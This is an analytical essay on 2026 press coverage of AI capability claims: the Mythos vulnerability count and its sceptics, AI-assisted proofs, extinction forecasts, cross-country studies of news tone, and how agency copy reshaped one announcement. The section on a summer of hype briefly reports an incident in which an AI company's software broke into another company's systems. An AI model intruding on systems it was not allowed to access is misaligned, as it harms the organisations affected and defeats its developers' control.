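Some of the sceptics were as careless as the reporters they criticized. Newport argued that cheap models could do what Mythos did, and cited what looked like three separate confirmations. The chief executive of Hugging Face, an AI company, had reported that small open-weight models (ones anybody can download) recovered "much of the same analysis" of the flaws that Anthropic highlighted. Stanislav Fort, an AI security expert, had found that all eight existing models he tried could spot a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system whose discovery Anthropic had presented as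 a feat. Schneier had concluded that nobody needed Mythos to find these flaws.

A reader commented on the post that the chief executive was only quoting the test that Fort had run with AISLE. Schneier and Lie also cited AISLE in their essay. Newport's three confirmations therefore seem to come from one experiment.

The experiment also tested something easier than what Anthropic claimed. The reader quoted AISLE's report, in which AISLE explained that it gave the models the vulnerable function directly (a short, self-contained piece of a program), often with a hint about what to look for. AISLE called the results "an upper bound" on what the models would achieve if they had to search a whole program unaided. Newport left that condition out, which is the same fault as quoting a benchmark score without the test setup. Schneier and Lie also left it out when they wrote that AISLE had replicated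 many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models.

AISLE answered the objection by arguing that a well-designed system breaks a program into small pieces anyway, and that Anthropic's does too. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic had copies of its model read one file each. But those copies didn't know which files contained a flaw, and the reader pointed out that AISLE had not reproduced the search, which is the hardest step.

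The search is hard because a model must also avoid flagging sound code. Schneier and Lie mention research in which similar models that detected nearly every real bug also reported plausible but imaginary ones in code that was already fixed. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, and a small model flags that one along with a tenth of the sound ones. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms. Given only the flawed function, the same model gets a perfect score. Eight correct answers out of eight show that small models can analyse a flaw once somebody has located it, but not that they could have found it themselves.

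Newport also judged the improvement modest, because Mythos had scored 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark and Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6%. Those scores mean, though, that the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. The gap was much larger on another test, in which Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks and the previous model produced two. Newport relayed a fair objection to the Firefox result, that the attacks needed some common security features to be switched off. But Newport's suggestion that Mythos might be Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks is hard to reconcile with the more than one thousand severe flaws that reviewers had confirmed by late May.

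### Misquotations and a misread blog post

Schneier and Lie were right to ask in April how often Mythos raised false alarms. Anthropic partly answered them five weeks later, when it reported that reviewers had judged 90.6% of the severe findings they examined to be real. That figure is weak evidence about the model's unfiltered output.

They described the claim less carefully. They wrote that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities "across every major operating system and browser". Anthropic had written that the thousands included *some* in every major operating system and browser, as an anonymous commenter pointed out beneath the essay. They also wrote that contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings 198 times, but 198 was the total number of reports checked.

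Another commenter argued that there was no evidence for Anthropic's claims because no flood of critical patches had appeared. Only ten days had passed since the announcement, so the patches would have been missing even if the claims were true.

A debunking by the Substack writer Devansh, which two of Schneier's commenters recommended, was less accurate still. BigSneakyDuck, a user of a forum for BSD operating systems, listed its errors. Devansh wrote that the earlier model Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview, found "the Linux kernel bug", but Carlini and colleagues stated on 7 April that Mythos Preview found several Linux kernel vulnerabilities. Devansh also claimed that Opus 4.6 found all five flaws listed in a blog post by Michael Lynch, who hadn't said which model found them. BigSneakyDuck traced one of the five to a fix that Carlini and colleagues credit to Mythos Preview.

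The technology site The Register repeated the Linux error, and BigSneakyDuck complained that its journalist could have gone straight to the sources Devansh cited. BigSneakyDuck also suspected that AI had written much of Devansh's article, but the only evidence offered was the article's style and theme and the strangeness of its mistakes. The thread is anonymous and on a small forum, and grahamperrin has since deleted the opening message. But its argument rests on public records of changes to Linux, so anybody can check it, whereas most readers could not check Anthropic's claim in April.

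Other sceptics questioned Anthropic's motives. *against credulous ai hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a commentator named Wiblin for ignoring the possibility that Anthropic published its claims without releasing the model to build excitement before selling shares to the public. A planned share sale is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

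### A summer of hype

The broadest criticism of the year's coverage came in September. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington reviewed the summer's main AI stories. These included the Mythos claim and a later hacking incident in which OpenAI's software broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents involving their own models, and Anthropic and OpenAI each announced breakthroughs in mathematics. Gebru and Bender asked whether these were civilisation-changing breakthroughs or only marketing.

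Gebru and Bender answered that the claims looked weaker once experts in the relevant fields examined them. They attributed the hacking to poor security and said the mathematical results were less new than they had looked. Bianet's Turkish translation, *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), also summarizes their objection that calling software a "superintelligence" or a "rogue model" shifts responsibility from the companies that build it to the product, while advertising the product as superhuman. They complained that much of the press had repeated this language breathlessly.

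The essay spread widely for a correction. MIT Technology Review published it on 22 September, its Japanese edition followed two days later, and Bianet published a translation on 28 September. The essay too contains a small error, dating the Mythos claim to the end of April instead of 7 April.

MIT Technology Review's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* (2026), also from the Japanese edition, supports the point about the hacking by describing the model in the incident as badly trained rather than too clever. It comes from the same magazine, so the support isn't fully independent. The fears of April and the Reuters analysis of May were both about criminals getting hold of a powerful model, and neither covered the possibility that the companies' own models would be the intruders.

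### What the mathematicians doubted

Doubts about the mathematics had been building for months. In mid-May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. A May post on Marcus on AI, the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, suggested that the experiment might have more to do with marketing than with advancing the field. In June, Boston Review complained that even Science and Nature were repeating industry talking points, and Futurism reported that more than 150 mathematics experts had signed a declaration warning governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's ability to solve hard problems.

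In August OpenAI published ten more results. One settled a long-standing question about *groups*, sets of mathematical objects that combine according to fixed rules. Mathematicians had wondered whether every group is sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. OpenAI's model found that at least one group is not. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge mathematician, was stunned until he read the paper as he would have read a human's. He and some of his colleagues then concluded that it was less novel than it had seemed and was pasted together from ideas in earlier work.

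Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted that year's AI results into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and new applications of known techniques. That was a fair description in August, but it challenged the results' originality and who deserved credit for them, not their correctness. The question about soficity was settled regardless of who first had the ideas.

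In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which gathered more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind and so has a stake in the question, replied that their objections "will not age well" (Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026)). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before, for example when mathematicians began accepting computer-assisted proofs.

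OpenAI released another large batch of results on 6 October, and its post on X had 15.2 million views within a day. *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), written in a hurry before a flight, objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor how often the model failed. Without the failure rate, nobody could tell how good the model was at mathematics in general. A model that solves ten problems out of twelve is much more capable than one that solves ten out of ten thousand, but an announcement of ten solutions would look the same for both.

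### The proofs of November

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a 250,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, produced with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Three months earlier Anthropic had published an attempt by Claude to prove it. Marcus, a leading sceptic, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026). He also corrected a belief, common on social media, that AI had solved the problem alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus doubted that current AI could have done it without such help.

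Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. VP and VNP are classes of calculation, and the problem concerns two numbers that one can compute from a square grid of numbers. The *determinant* is easy to compute even for a large grid. The *permanent* has almost the same formula, except that every minus sign becomes a plus. For a grid of two rows and two columns, with *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*, they are:

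determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The proofs show that no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of the grid's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), called it the most important result of the year in the field, at least for now.

Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Anyone can run this check, so readers don't have to trust Anthropic or OpenAI that the reasoning is sound, whereas no comparable check exists for a count of secret vulnerabilities. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP, but that takes far less work than reading the proof.

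Gebru and Bender were right to doubt the novelty of some of the summer's results, as experts had documented in August. But within nine weeks, their doubt was no longer a good guide to what AI could do in mathematics. They were also wrong to treat real breakthroughs and marketing as alternatives, since a company can advertise a true result.

Their argument about responsibility still holds, because it never depended on the models being weak. If OpenAI's software breaks into another company's systems, OpenAI is responsible whether the model was brilliant or badly trained. The claim that companies choose words like "rogue" to escape blame is harder to establish, since it concerns motives. Marcus's question about failure rates also still applies, because a proof that passes Lean's check may have come after any number of failed attempts.

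Some critics think accuracy is the wrong test. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that hype is a problem because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry and leaves the public little say. Green therefore recommends contesting the industry's legitimacy rather than trying to improve public knowledge of AI. This explains why a true claim can still serve a company's interests. But people who decide how to respond to AI also need to know what it can do, and a critic who dismisses real results will lose credibility when those results are confirmed.

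### "Parrot the round numbers"

Accuracy is hardest to judge when the claim is a forecast. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would kill everyone within about ten years at 10%. Others gave estimates of up to 30%.

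Ioan Marc Jones, writing for the British campaign Pull The Plug, complained that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence" (Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*). Jones calls it *criti-hype* when a company advertises the power of its technology by criticising it in alarming terms. Similarly, the summary of Philip Ball's Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) describes the extinction story as "imposed by the AI industry itself". Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, see enthusiasts and doomsayers as alike because both believe that powerful AI is inevitable.

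None of these critics counted articles, so "seldom" is an impression, like Schneier's complaint about Mythos coverage. The critics also simplified what they attacked. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026), the journalist Karl Bode called the press's interest in doomsday a misdirection. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), Bode accused news outlets of presenting AI as already conscious in the way people are, and as about to wipe out humanity. Coxon's warning, as Gebru and Bender report it, was about where the companies were heading, not about software that was already conscious.

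Critics also differed on the number, with Jones reporting Hubinger's estimate as 10% and Meghan Houser, in *The Other AIs* (Houser, 2026), reporting it as greater than 10%.

The case for reporting such warnings is that uncertain danger is still news. Newspapers report a scientist's fears about a volcano before it erupts, and a resignation from a leading lab is an event in its own right. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published the same day as Bode's first article, drew the opposite conclusion from the same news and called for aggressive regulation. Houser, who thinks the estimates are hype, still welcomed the attention they brought from lawmakers. Jones concedes that AI could help build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and worries that inflated predictions make those dangers harder to take seriously.

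The comparison with volcanoes is limited because volcanologists have records of past eruptions, and nobody has a record of past extinctions by AI. Reporters could not have verified the 10%, but they could have asked Hubinger how he arrived at it and what chain of events he had in mind, found out how far other researchers disagreed, and told readers that it was a personal judgment. Hugh Linehan of The Irish Times wrote in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026) that the coverage had left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

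## How AI coverage differs between countries

The critics of doomsday stories were mostly writing about American and British news. Newspapers in India, China and the Gulf write about AI more favourably, so people in different countries can get quite different impressions of the same technology. Researchers who have compared tens of thousands of articles across countries broadly agree that North American coverage is more negative than most, but they have made less progress in explaining why.

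### Tone in four regions

The most detailed comparison, by Piper and Pearman, covers 12 English-language news outlets from January 2022 to September 2024. A search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" returned 48,201 articles, but many mentioned AI only in passing or had nothing to do with it, such as stories about Air India. An AI model picked out the 8,924 that were mainly about AI. Piper and Pearman also randomly sampled 1,000 of the rejected articles from each region to see how its press writes about other subjects.

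In North America, 33.1% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in China, India and the Middle East. North American articles more often carried lessons about scepticism, risk, greed and bias, and less often carried lessons about progress, prosperity and cooperation. Vicsek and colleagues also found a generally cautious tone in three leading American newspapers.

North American journalists were even more negative about other subjects than about AI. In North America, 40.8% of the articles on other subjects were negative, against 14.9% to 24.5% in other regions. This regional gap was about as wide as the one for AI, which suggests that American and Canadian newspapers don't single AI out for criticism.

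Piper and Pearman then tested how much of the regional difference in cautionary lessons was due to tone. They counted an article as cautionary if an AI model's summary of its lesson included at least one of 13 words, such as "risk", "privacy" or "accountability". North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to be cautionary than articles from elsewhere. Among articles of the same tone, the gap was 5.0 points. About two-thirds of the original gap arose because North America had more negative articles, which more often carry cautionary lessons.

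The remaining gap came from China and India, and it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when Piper and Pearman left out one newspaper at a time. Articles from the Middle East were as likely to be cautionary as North American articles of the same tone.

This adjustment can't distinguish a press that is gloomy in general from one that is worried about AI. Piper and Pearman asked the models whether a story represented *AI* positively, negatively or neutrally, not whether the story as a whole was negative. If an American newspaper were cheerful about everything except AI, its AI stories would still be rated negative. Comparing them only with other negative AI stories would remove much of the newspaper's extra caution, as the adjustment did in the real data.

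Evidence that the press is gloomy in general therefore has to come from the comparison articles. That evidence is also imperfect, because the models were given the same question about AI for stories that hardly mentioned it, and nobody knows how they applied the question to those stories.

The list of 13 words is another weakness. It includes "safety", "security" and "trust", so a positive article about an AI system that makes airports safer could count as cautionary. The same models judged both the tone and the lesson, so a model that misread an article could easily get both wrong in the same direction.

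The regional samples are narrower than their names suggest. Two newspapers from the United Arab Emirates, The National and Gulf News, supplied four-fifths of the Middle Eastern articles about AI. The only outlets representing China are the state-owned China Daily and the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba, which develops AI models, bought in 2016.

### Which dangers make the news

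Besides tone, coverage can differ in which of AI's dangers journalists write about. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared this in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, using English-language articles from freely accessible news sites in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 12,385 articles that reported some harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. Its sorting agreed closely with their own on a test set of 300 harms.

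The table shows the share of each country's articles that covered four of the categories. One article could cover several.

| Kind of risk | US | UK | Australia | South Africa | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.8% | 34.5% | 44.6% | 28.9% | 25.1% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 32.5% | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 20.5% | 24.2% | 15.5% | 25.9% |
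| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 21.9% | 18.9% | 16.4% | 15.4% |

Malicious use, including cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns, was the most common worry in four of the six countries. Journalists in the United States and South Africa wrote more often about social and economic harm. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the South African result may reflect the importance of social justice in the country's politics, but they stress that interpreting it properly would require local scholars.

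Because the researchers kept only articles that report a harm, the table can't show which country's coverage is more negative overall. American sites also supplied nearly two-thirds of the articles, leaving an average of about 900 for each of the other countries. The researchers could not collect articles behind paywalls, which probably excluded most of the American newspapers that Piper and Pearman studied, so the two studies largely describe different parts of the American press.

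Allaham and colleagues also compared 69 American sites by political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the articles on the most right-leaning sites, 43.1% covered malicious use and 36.1% covered discrimination and toxic content. Both figures are higher than any country's in the table, so coverage can differ more by political leaning within one country than it does between countries. However, the right-leaning group has only about 460 articles.

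A single risk category can also include opposite complaints. Under malicious use, right-leaning sites reported that the government might make AI "woke", while left-leaning sites reported that AI could help spread far-right conspiracy theories. Under safety failures, left-leaning sites described models as unreliable, with safeguards that users could easily break, while right-leaning sites concentrated on AI becoming powerful enough to cause mass harm or human extinction. Readers of the left-leaning coverage of safety failures would get the impression that AI is weaker than its makers say, and readers of the right-leaning coverage that it is dangerously strong.

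### Wider comparisons and their methods

*Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence* (Ittefaq and colleagues, 2025), the earlier large comparison that Piper and Pearman credit, examined 12 countries, rich and poor. It too found North American news relatively negative. Piper and Pearman place it among studies that score articles with word lists or use topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together. They consider the results of such methods hard to interpret reliably.

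Bárbara Mota's comparison of press coverage in richer and poorer countries goes back furthest. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Weapon, wonder or both?* (2026), Mota analysed 6,829 articles about AI and politics published from 2010 to 2024 in twelve major newspapers, six from the global North and six from the South. The number of articles more than sextupled in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Rivalry between China and the United States was one of the main themes, and the newspapers often described it as a race.

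The conference abstract *Power, Emotion and AI*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that 41.7% of headlines in technologically dominant countries were negative, while 51.5% of coverage in dependent economies was positive. These figures can't be compared directly, because up to 48.5% of coverage in dependent economies could have been negative, a larger share than in the dominant countries. The difference in tone may well be real, but confirming it would require the same measure for both groups.

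Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that Carma, a company that sells media analysis, examined 12,000 articles from 500 outlets in 37 markets during 2025 and found 57% of coverage positive. European coverage was more cautious, and outlets in the Middle East and North Africa tended to present AI as an opportunity for development. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. The sample averages only 24 articles per outlet, so the result depends heavily on how Carma chose the articles.

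Some comparisons are too small to support any conclusion about countries. *News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News* (2026) compares Al Jazeera English, CNA and CNN using 44 stories. Only ten are from Al Jazeera, so a single story changes its result by ten percentage points.

Even in large studies, though, the results can depend on the method. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) had eleven trained people code 1,588 articles from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States, and then analysed the coverage with software. Both methods found that the most common theme was progress, meaning AI's practical effects on everyday life. But the human coders found mostly favourable arguments under that theme, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones.

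Zai and colleagues explain that the software judged combinations of words without their context. A hopeful article about AI that detects tumours, for example, may contain many words such as "cancer" and "death". If newspapers in one country write more about medicine and those in another write more about shopping, such software could report a difference in subject as a difference in attitude. Newer language models use context better, but they have their own biases, and Piper and Pearman's two models agreed only moderately on the most common lessons.

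### Newspapers in other languages

Zai and colleagues are among the few researchers to include newspapers in a language other than English. Their sample contains Süddeutsche Zeitung and Bild from Germany, and Tages-Anzeiger and Blick from Switzerland. They did not compare the two countries, which they chose partly because they expected similar coverage. The data are online, so another researcher could compare them. The sample ends on 17 November 2022, less than two weeks before ChatGPT's launch.

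An earlier German study by Köstler and Ossewaarde found that hopes for a strong "German AI" were prominent in political and media discussion of AI. Zai and colleagues note that it also found accusations that the government used ethics as a fig leaf to calm a sceptical public. German journalists could therefore share the government's industrial hopes and still criticize its strategy.

*When ChatGPT Took Center Stage* (Kung, 2026) analyses 988 Chinese-language articles about generative AI from four news outlets in Taiwan, one of them a business newspaper. Kung found the coverage optimistic. Taiwanese companies make many of the chips that AI depends on, and journalists often connected the technology with Taiwan's competitiveness and development. The study, a master's thesis, covers only Taiwan, so it can't show whether coverage elsewhere has the same national focus.

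Research on mainland China covers newspapers for local readers and state media aimed at foreigners, such as the broadcaster CGTN. In *On the use of pride, hope and fear*, van Noort (2022) studied 50 English-language CGTN videos posted between 2016 and March 2021, and found pride in Chinese achievements and hope of catching up with the United States. The videos also discussed risks of AI, such as lost jobs and threats to privacy. They were the first 50 results of a YouTube search, so YouTube's ranking partly determined the sample.

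*The representation of artificial intelligence in China's regional media* (Smirnova, Ilchenko and Ju, 2026) compares 343 items that two regional newspapers published in 2024. Dazhong Daily, in Shandong province, presented AI mainly as a means of modernising industry and carrying out government policy. Yangcheng Evening News, in Guangdong, paid more attention to international trends and the market. Two newspapers can't represent the whole country, but the contrast between them is a reason not to treat Chinese coverage as uniform.

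The comparison of The New York Times, de Volkskrant and Folha de S.Paulo that the University of Manchester described found that journalists in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil wrote about AI in broadly similar ways, with fewer differences than the regional studies might suggest. However, all three are prestigious national newspapers, and their journalists may have more in common with each other than with tabloid journalists at home.

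### Why the coverage differs

The best-supported explanation for the negative tone of North American AI coverage is that North American news is more negative in general, since the comparison articles on other subjects are more negative too. This doesn't explain why North American news is more negative, or why topics differ between countries, such as South African journalists' greater interest in social and economic harm.

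State control is an obvious possible explanation for China's coverage. Van Noort quotes the government's 2017 AI plan, which called for "timely publicity of new progress in AI" in traditional and new media. The practice has continued. On 17 August 2026, according to China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, the front page of the People's Daily carried two matching columns praising China's AI policies, one for their benefits at home and the other for their benefits to the world. Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* (2026) describes a broader Communist Party demand that media emphasise positives and suppress criticism.

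State control can't be the main reason AI coverage is more positive outside North America. In Piper and Pearman's statistical model, the odds that an AI article was positive rather than negative were about 5.5 times as high in China as in North America. The odds in India were almost the same as in China, even though the three Indian newspapers they studied are privately owned. State control may matter more for the lessons articles draw. Among articles of the same tone, those from China had the lowest odds of being cautionary, about 35% below North America's, compared with 21% below for India. Comparing China Daily with the South China Morning Post would be a better test, but Piper and Pearman reported results only by region.

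National industrial ambitions could explain coverage in Taiwan, Shandong and the Gulf, where journalists presented AI as a means of development. They don't explain why American newspapers aren't among the most enthusiastic, given the country's large stake in the industry. Optimism may come from the hope of catching up with a leader, as in CGTN's videos, but Taiwan's coverage is optimistic about an industry in which Taiwan already leads. The evidence is also circumstantial, since none of these studies measured a country's ambitions and tested whether coverage changed with them.

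*Power, Emotion and AI* attributes differences in coverage to who has the technology. It argues that the media encourage scepticism and regulatory caution where technological power is concentrated, and hope in countries that depend on others' technology. A simple version of this idea is that newspapers are more critical when a frontier lab is based in their own country, perhaps because reporters live close to its controversies.

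The evidence gives little support to a simple link between how a country's press covers AI and whether the country has leading AI companies. China has such companies, although whether any of them counts as a frontier lab depends on the definition, and the Chinese newspapers in these studies were favourable. Journalists in the Netherlands and Brazil wrote much like those in the United States. Britain, the home of Google DeepMind, and Australia, which has no comparable company, have nearly identical figures for malicious use in the table above.

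No researcher has yet separated these explanations properly, because they overlap. China, for example, has state-controlled media, an industrial plan and advanced AI companies, and a comparison of four regions offers too few cases to tell which one matters. Researchers could learn more by comparing newspapers within a country and by following the same newspapers before and after a government adopts an AI strategy.

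### What the comparisons leave out

Most cross-national research relies on English-language news. Even the 24,827 articles in *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, which come from around the world, are all in English. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024), ideas about "artificial intelligence" vary between cultures and languages, so accounts of AI that are common in richer countries may be less so in poorer ones.

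Wire stories make national comparisons harder. Piper and Pearman did not separate the newspapers' own reporting from agency copy, so some of the articles they counted as Indian or Emirati may have come from elsewhere. This would tend to make regions' coverage look more alike than their local reporting is. The headline of a 2025 article in South Africa's Daily Maverick, *Hype and Western values are shaping AI reporting in Africa*, suggests a wider foreign influence, in which local reporters adopt foreign assumptions as well as foreign text.

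The samples are also old for such a fast-moving subject. Piper and Pearman's ended in September 2024, Allaham and colleagues' in October 2024, Mota's and Smirnova and colleagues' also in 2024, and Carma's in December 2025. All of them ended before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and before that year's other main capability claims. Piper and Pearman expect regional habits of coverage to last because the overall tone of the news changes slowly. But it is unusual for a company to call its own model too dangerous to release, and this may have alarmed newspapers that usually welcome AI.

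None of the comparisons coded capability figures, so North America's more cautious tone doesn't show that its reporters are more careful with numbers. Piper and Pearman have published their dataset, so a researcher could search it for company figures and apply the five questions to each one. This would at least show how reporting practices differed between regions before 2026.

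## One announcement in six countries

None of the large comparisons of AI coverage examined how newsrooms in different countries reported the same figure from a company. Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026 allows a small test of this kind, because newsrooms in many countries worked from the same public documents and, within a few days, reported the same claim of thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities.

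### Which reports the comparison covers

The plan covers three outlets in each of the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China: a news agency or public broadcaster, a general newspaper and a business publication. It takes the first report each outlet published by 14 April. This rule yields only five of the eighteen planned articles.

In the United States, the public broadcaster NPR supplied Michigan Public's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026). The New York Times published Roose's *Anthropic Claims Its New A.I. Model, Mythos, Is a Cybersecurity ‘Reckoning’* (2026), and the business magazine Fortune published Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026).

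For Britain, the comparison includes an article from a general newspaper, The Guardian's *Anthropic Says Its Latest AI Model Can Expose Weaknesses in Software Security* (2026), but nothing from a business newspaper. The earliest item from the public broadcaster, the BBC's *Mythos* (2026), is a podcast episode from 16 April, two days too late to be included. For China, the comparison includes only a Reuters report that the state broadcaster CGTN republished in English. It doesn't cover Chinese-language newspapers or Japan.

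A search for German reports found none from before 9 June. German newsrooms almost certainly wrote about Mythos in April, so the gap is not evidence of a lack of interest. The table has no Indian agency, general newspaper or business newspaper, and uses a trade site, Telecom Live, instead. Its article, *Latest Anthropic AI model finds cracks in software defenses*, consists of the opening of a report by the French news agency AFP.

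An independent expert, for this purpose, is someone who works neither for Anthropic nor for a partner in Project Glasswing.

| Country | Outlet | Figure | Attributed to Anthropic? | 198 reviews mentioned? | Independent expert? | National angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Michigan Public (NPR), 11 April | None | Yes | No | Yes | Rivalry with China, Pentagon dispute |
| United States | Roose, New York Times, 7 April | "Thousands" | Yes | No | No | Access to the model, Pentagon dispute |
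| United States | Nolan, Fortune, 7 April | Thousands | Yes | No | No | Warnings to US officials |
| Britain | The Guardian (AFP text), 8 April | Thousands | No | No | No | None |
| China | CGTN (Reuters text) | "Thousands" | Yes | No | No | None in the Reuters text |
| India | Telecom Live (AFP text) | Thousands | No | No | No | None |
| Germany | None by 14 April | | | | | |
| Japan | Not covered | | | | | |

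No reporter mentioned the 198 reviewed reports, which appeared in the technical post by Carlini and colleagues but not in Anthropic's announcement. A second Fortune article, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (2026), published on 13 April, came closest. In it, a security officer points out that over 99% of the flaws had no patch, a figure from the same post.

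Only the American articles have a national angle. The only government mentioned in The Guardian's report is the American one, which had tried to end its contracts with Anthropic. India appears only in the report's photograph, which shows Dario Amodei and the head of Anthropic's Indian business at an event in Bengaluru. An American company made the announcement, and news agencies write for customers in many countries, so they have little reason to include details that matter to only one.

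Reporters differed even on the simplest figure in the announcement, the number of organisations with access. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners and more than 40 additional organisations, over 50 in all. NPR wrote "around 50". Roose described a group of more than 40 companies that included Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, merging the partners with the others. At Fortune, Nolan kept the two groups apart on 7 April, while Quiroz-Gutierrez merged them six days later. Nationality can't explain why two colleagues at one magazine differed on a publicly available figure.

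### Two agencies, two versions of the claim

The Guardian printed AFP's text almost unchanged. AFP's headline, *Latest Anthropic AI model finds cracks in software defenses*, also appeared, with spelling differences, at CP24 (2026) in Canada, The Star (2026) in Malaysia, TechCentral.ie (2026) in Ireland, eNCA in South Africa, and Telecom Live. Digital Journal, another Canadian outlet, named the reporter, Thomas Urbain. In total, seven outlets in six countries ran the same piece of reporting.

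The first sentence attributes the news to Anthropic, but the second has no attribution: "Mythos has laid bare thousands of vulnerabilities in commonly used applications". A generous reader may carry the attribution over, but a reader who sees only the second sentence will take the count as established. The Reuters report by Singh and Dastin attributed the count to the company, so whether readers saw it presented as a company's claim or as a fact depended partly on which agency their outlet used. The Star ran both reports, so its readers could have seen it presented both ways.

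AFP made several other changes, and they travelled with the text:

- Anthropic had called the vulnerabilities "high-severity", and AFP dropped the word.
- AFP wrote that no patch or fix existed. That was true of nearly all the flaws, but Anthropic had announced that its three main examples, including the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, were already patched.
- Anthropic wrote that automated tools had run one faulty line of video software five million times. In The Guardian's copy, the software's creators had tested the software itself that often.
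- AFP explained that a leak of some of the model's code had prompted Anthropic to publish a warning about it. According to Nolan, whose magazine broke the story in March, the leak was the warning, a draft blog post that Anthropic had made public by accident.

The last mistake probably comes from confusing two leaks. Anthropic had also leaked the source code of its programming tool, and The Guardian linked to its own story about that leak. The Star put the mistake in a photo caption, and CP24 in Canada and The Guardian in Britain also ran it. Any of their editors could have caught it by reading Fortune, but outlets buy agency copy to avoid that work.

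The Guardian's editors improved the headline by changing AFP's flat statement that the model "finds cracks" to "Anthropic says" that it "can expose weaknesses". The line beneath is less accurate because it says the model's purpose is to bolster defences, which is the purpose of Project Glasswing. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Roose that its skill at security did not come from special training.

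Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) shows that a short attribution can fix an unattributed claim. Its sentence about thousands of vulnerabilities "for which no fix exists" is close enough to AFP's to suggest a common source, but Semafor added "according to Anthropic".

Reuters' report also changed slightly as other outlets republished it. In Australia, iTnews used nearly the same headline, *Anthropic Touts AI Cyber Security Project* (2026). ARY News in Pakistan wrote that partners could preview "an advanced cybersecurity model". Two days after the announcement, Insurance Journal, an American trade publication, ran Singh and Dastin's report with the correct wording, "an advanced model with cybersecurity capabilities". Either an editor there fixed the phrase or Reuters had corrected its text in the meantime.

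German outlets shared copy in the same way when Anthropic released a restricted version of Mythos in June. The regional paper Tageblatt's *Anthropic macht Top-KI-Modell mit Einschränkungen verfügbar* (2026) is timestamped 20:15 on 9 June. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Anthropic macht Top-KI-Modell mit Einschränkungen verfügbar*, credited to the German agency dpa, followed two minutes later with the same headline and summary. The summary states as fact that Mythos had alarmed the industry by finding flaws that had gone unnoticed for years, but doesn't say how many.

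In Switzerland, Manser's *Anthropic veröffentlicht KI-Modell Mythos in abgespeckter Version* used almost the same summary but cut the clause about the flaws. Readers of that summary learned that the model had alarmed the industry, but not why.

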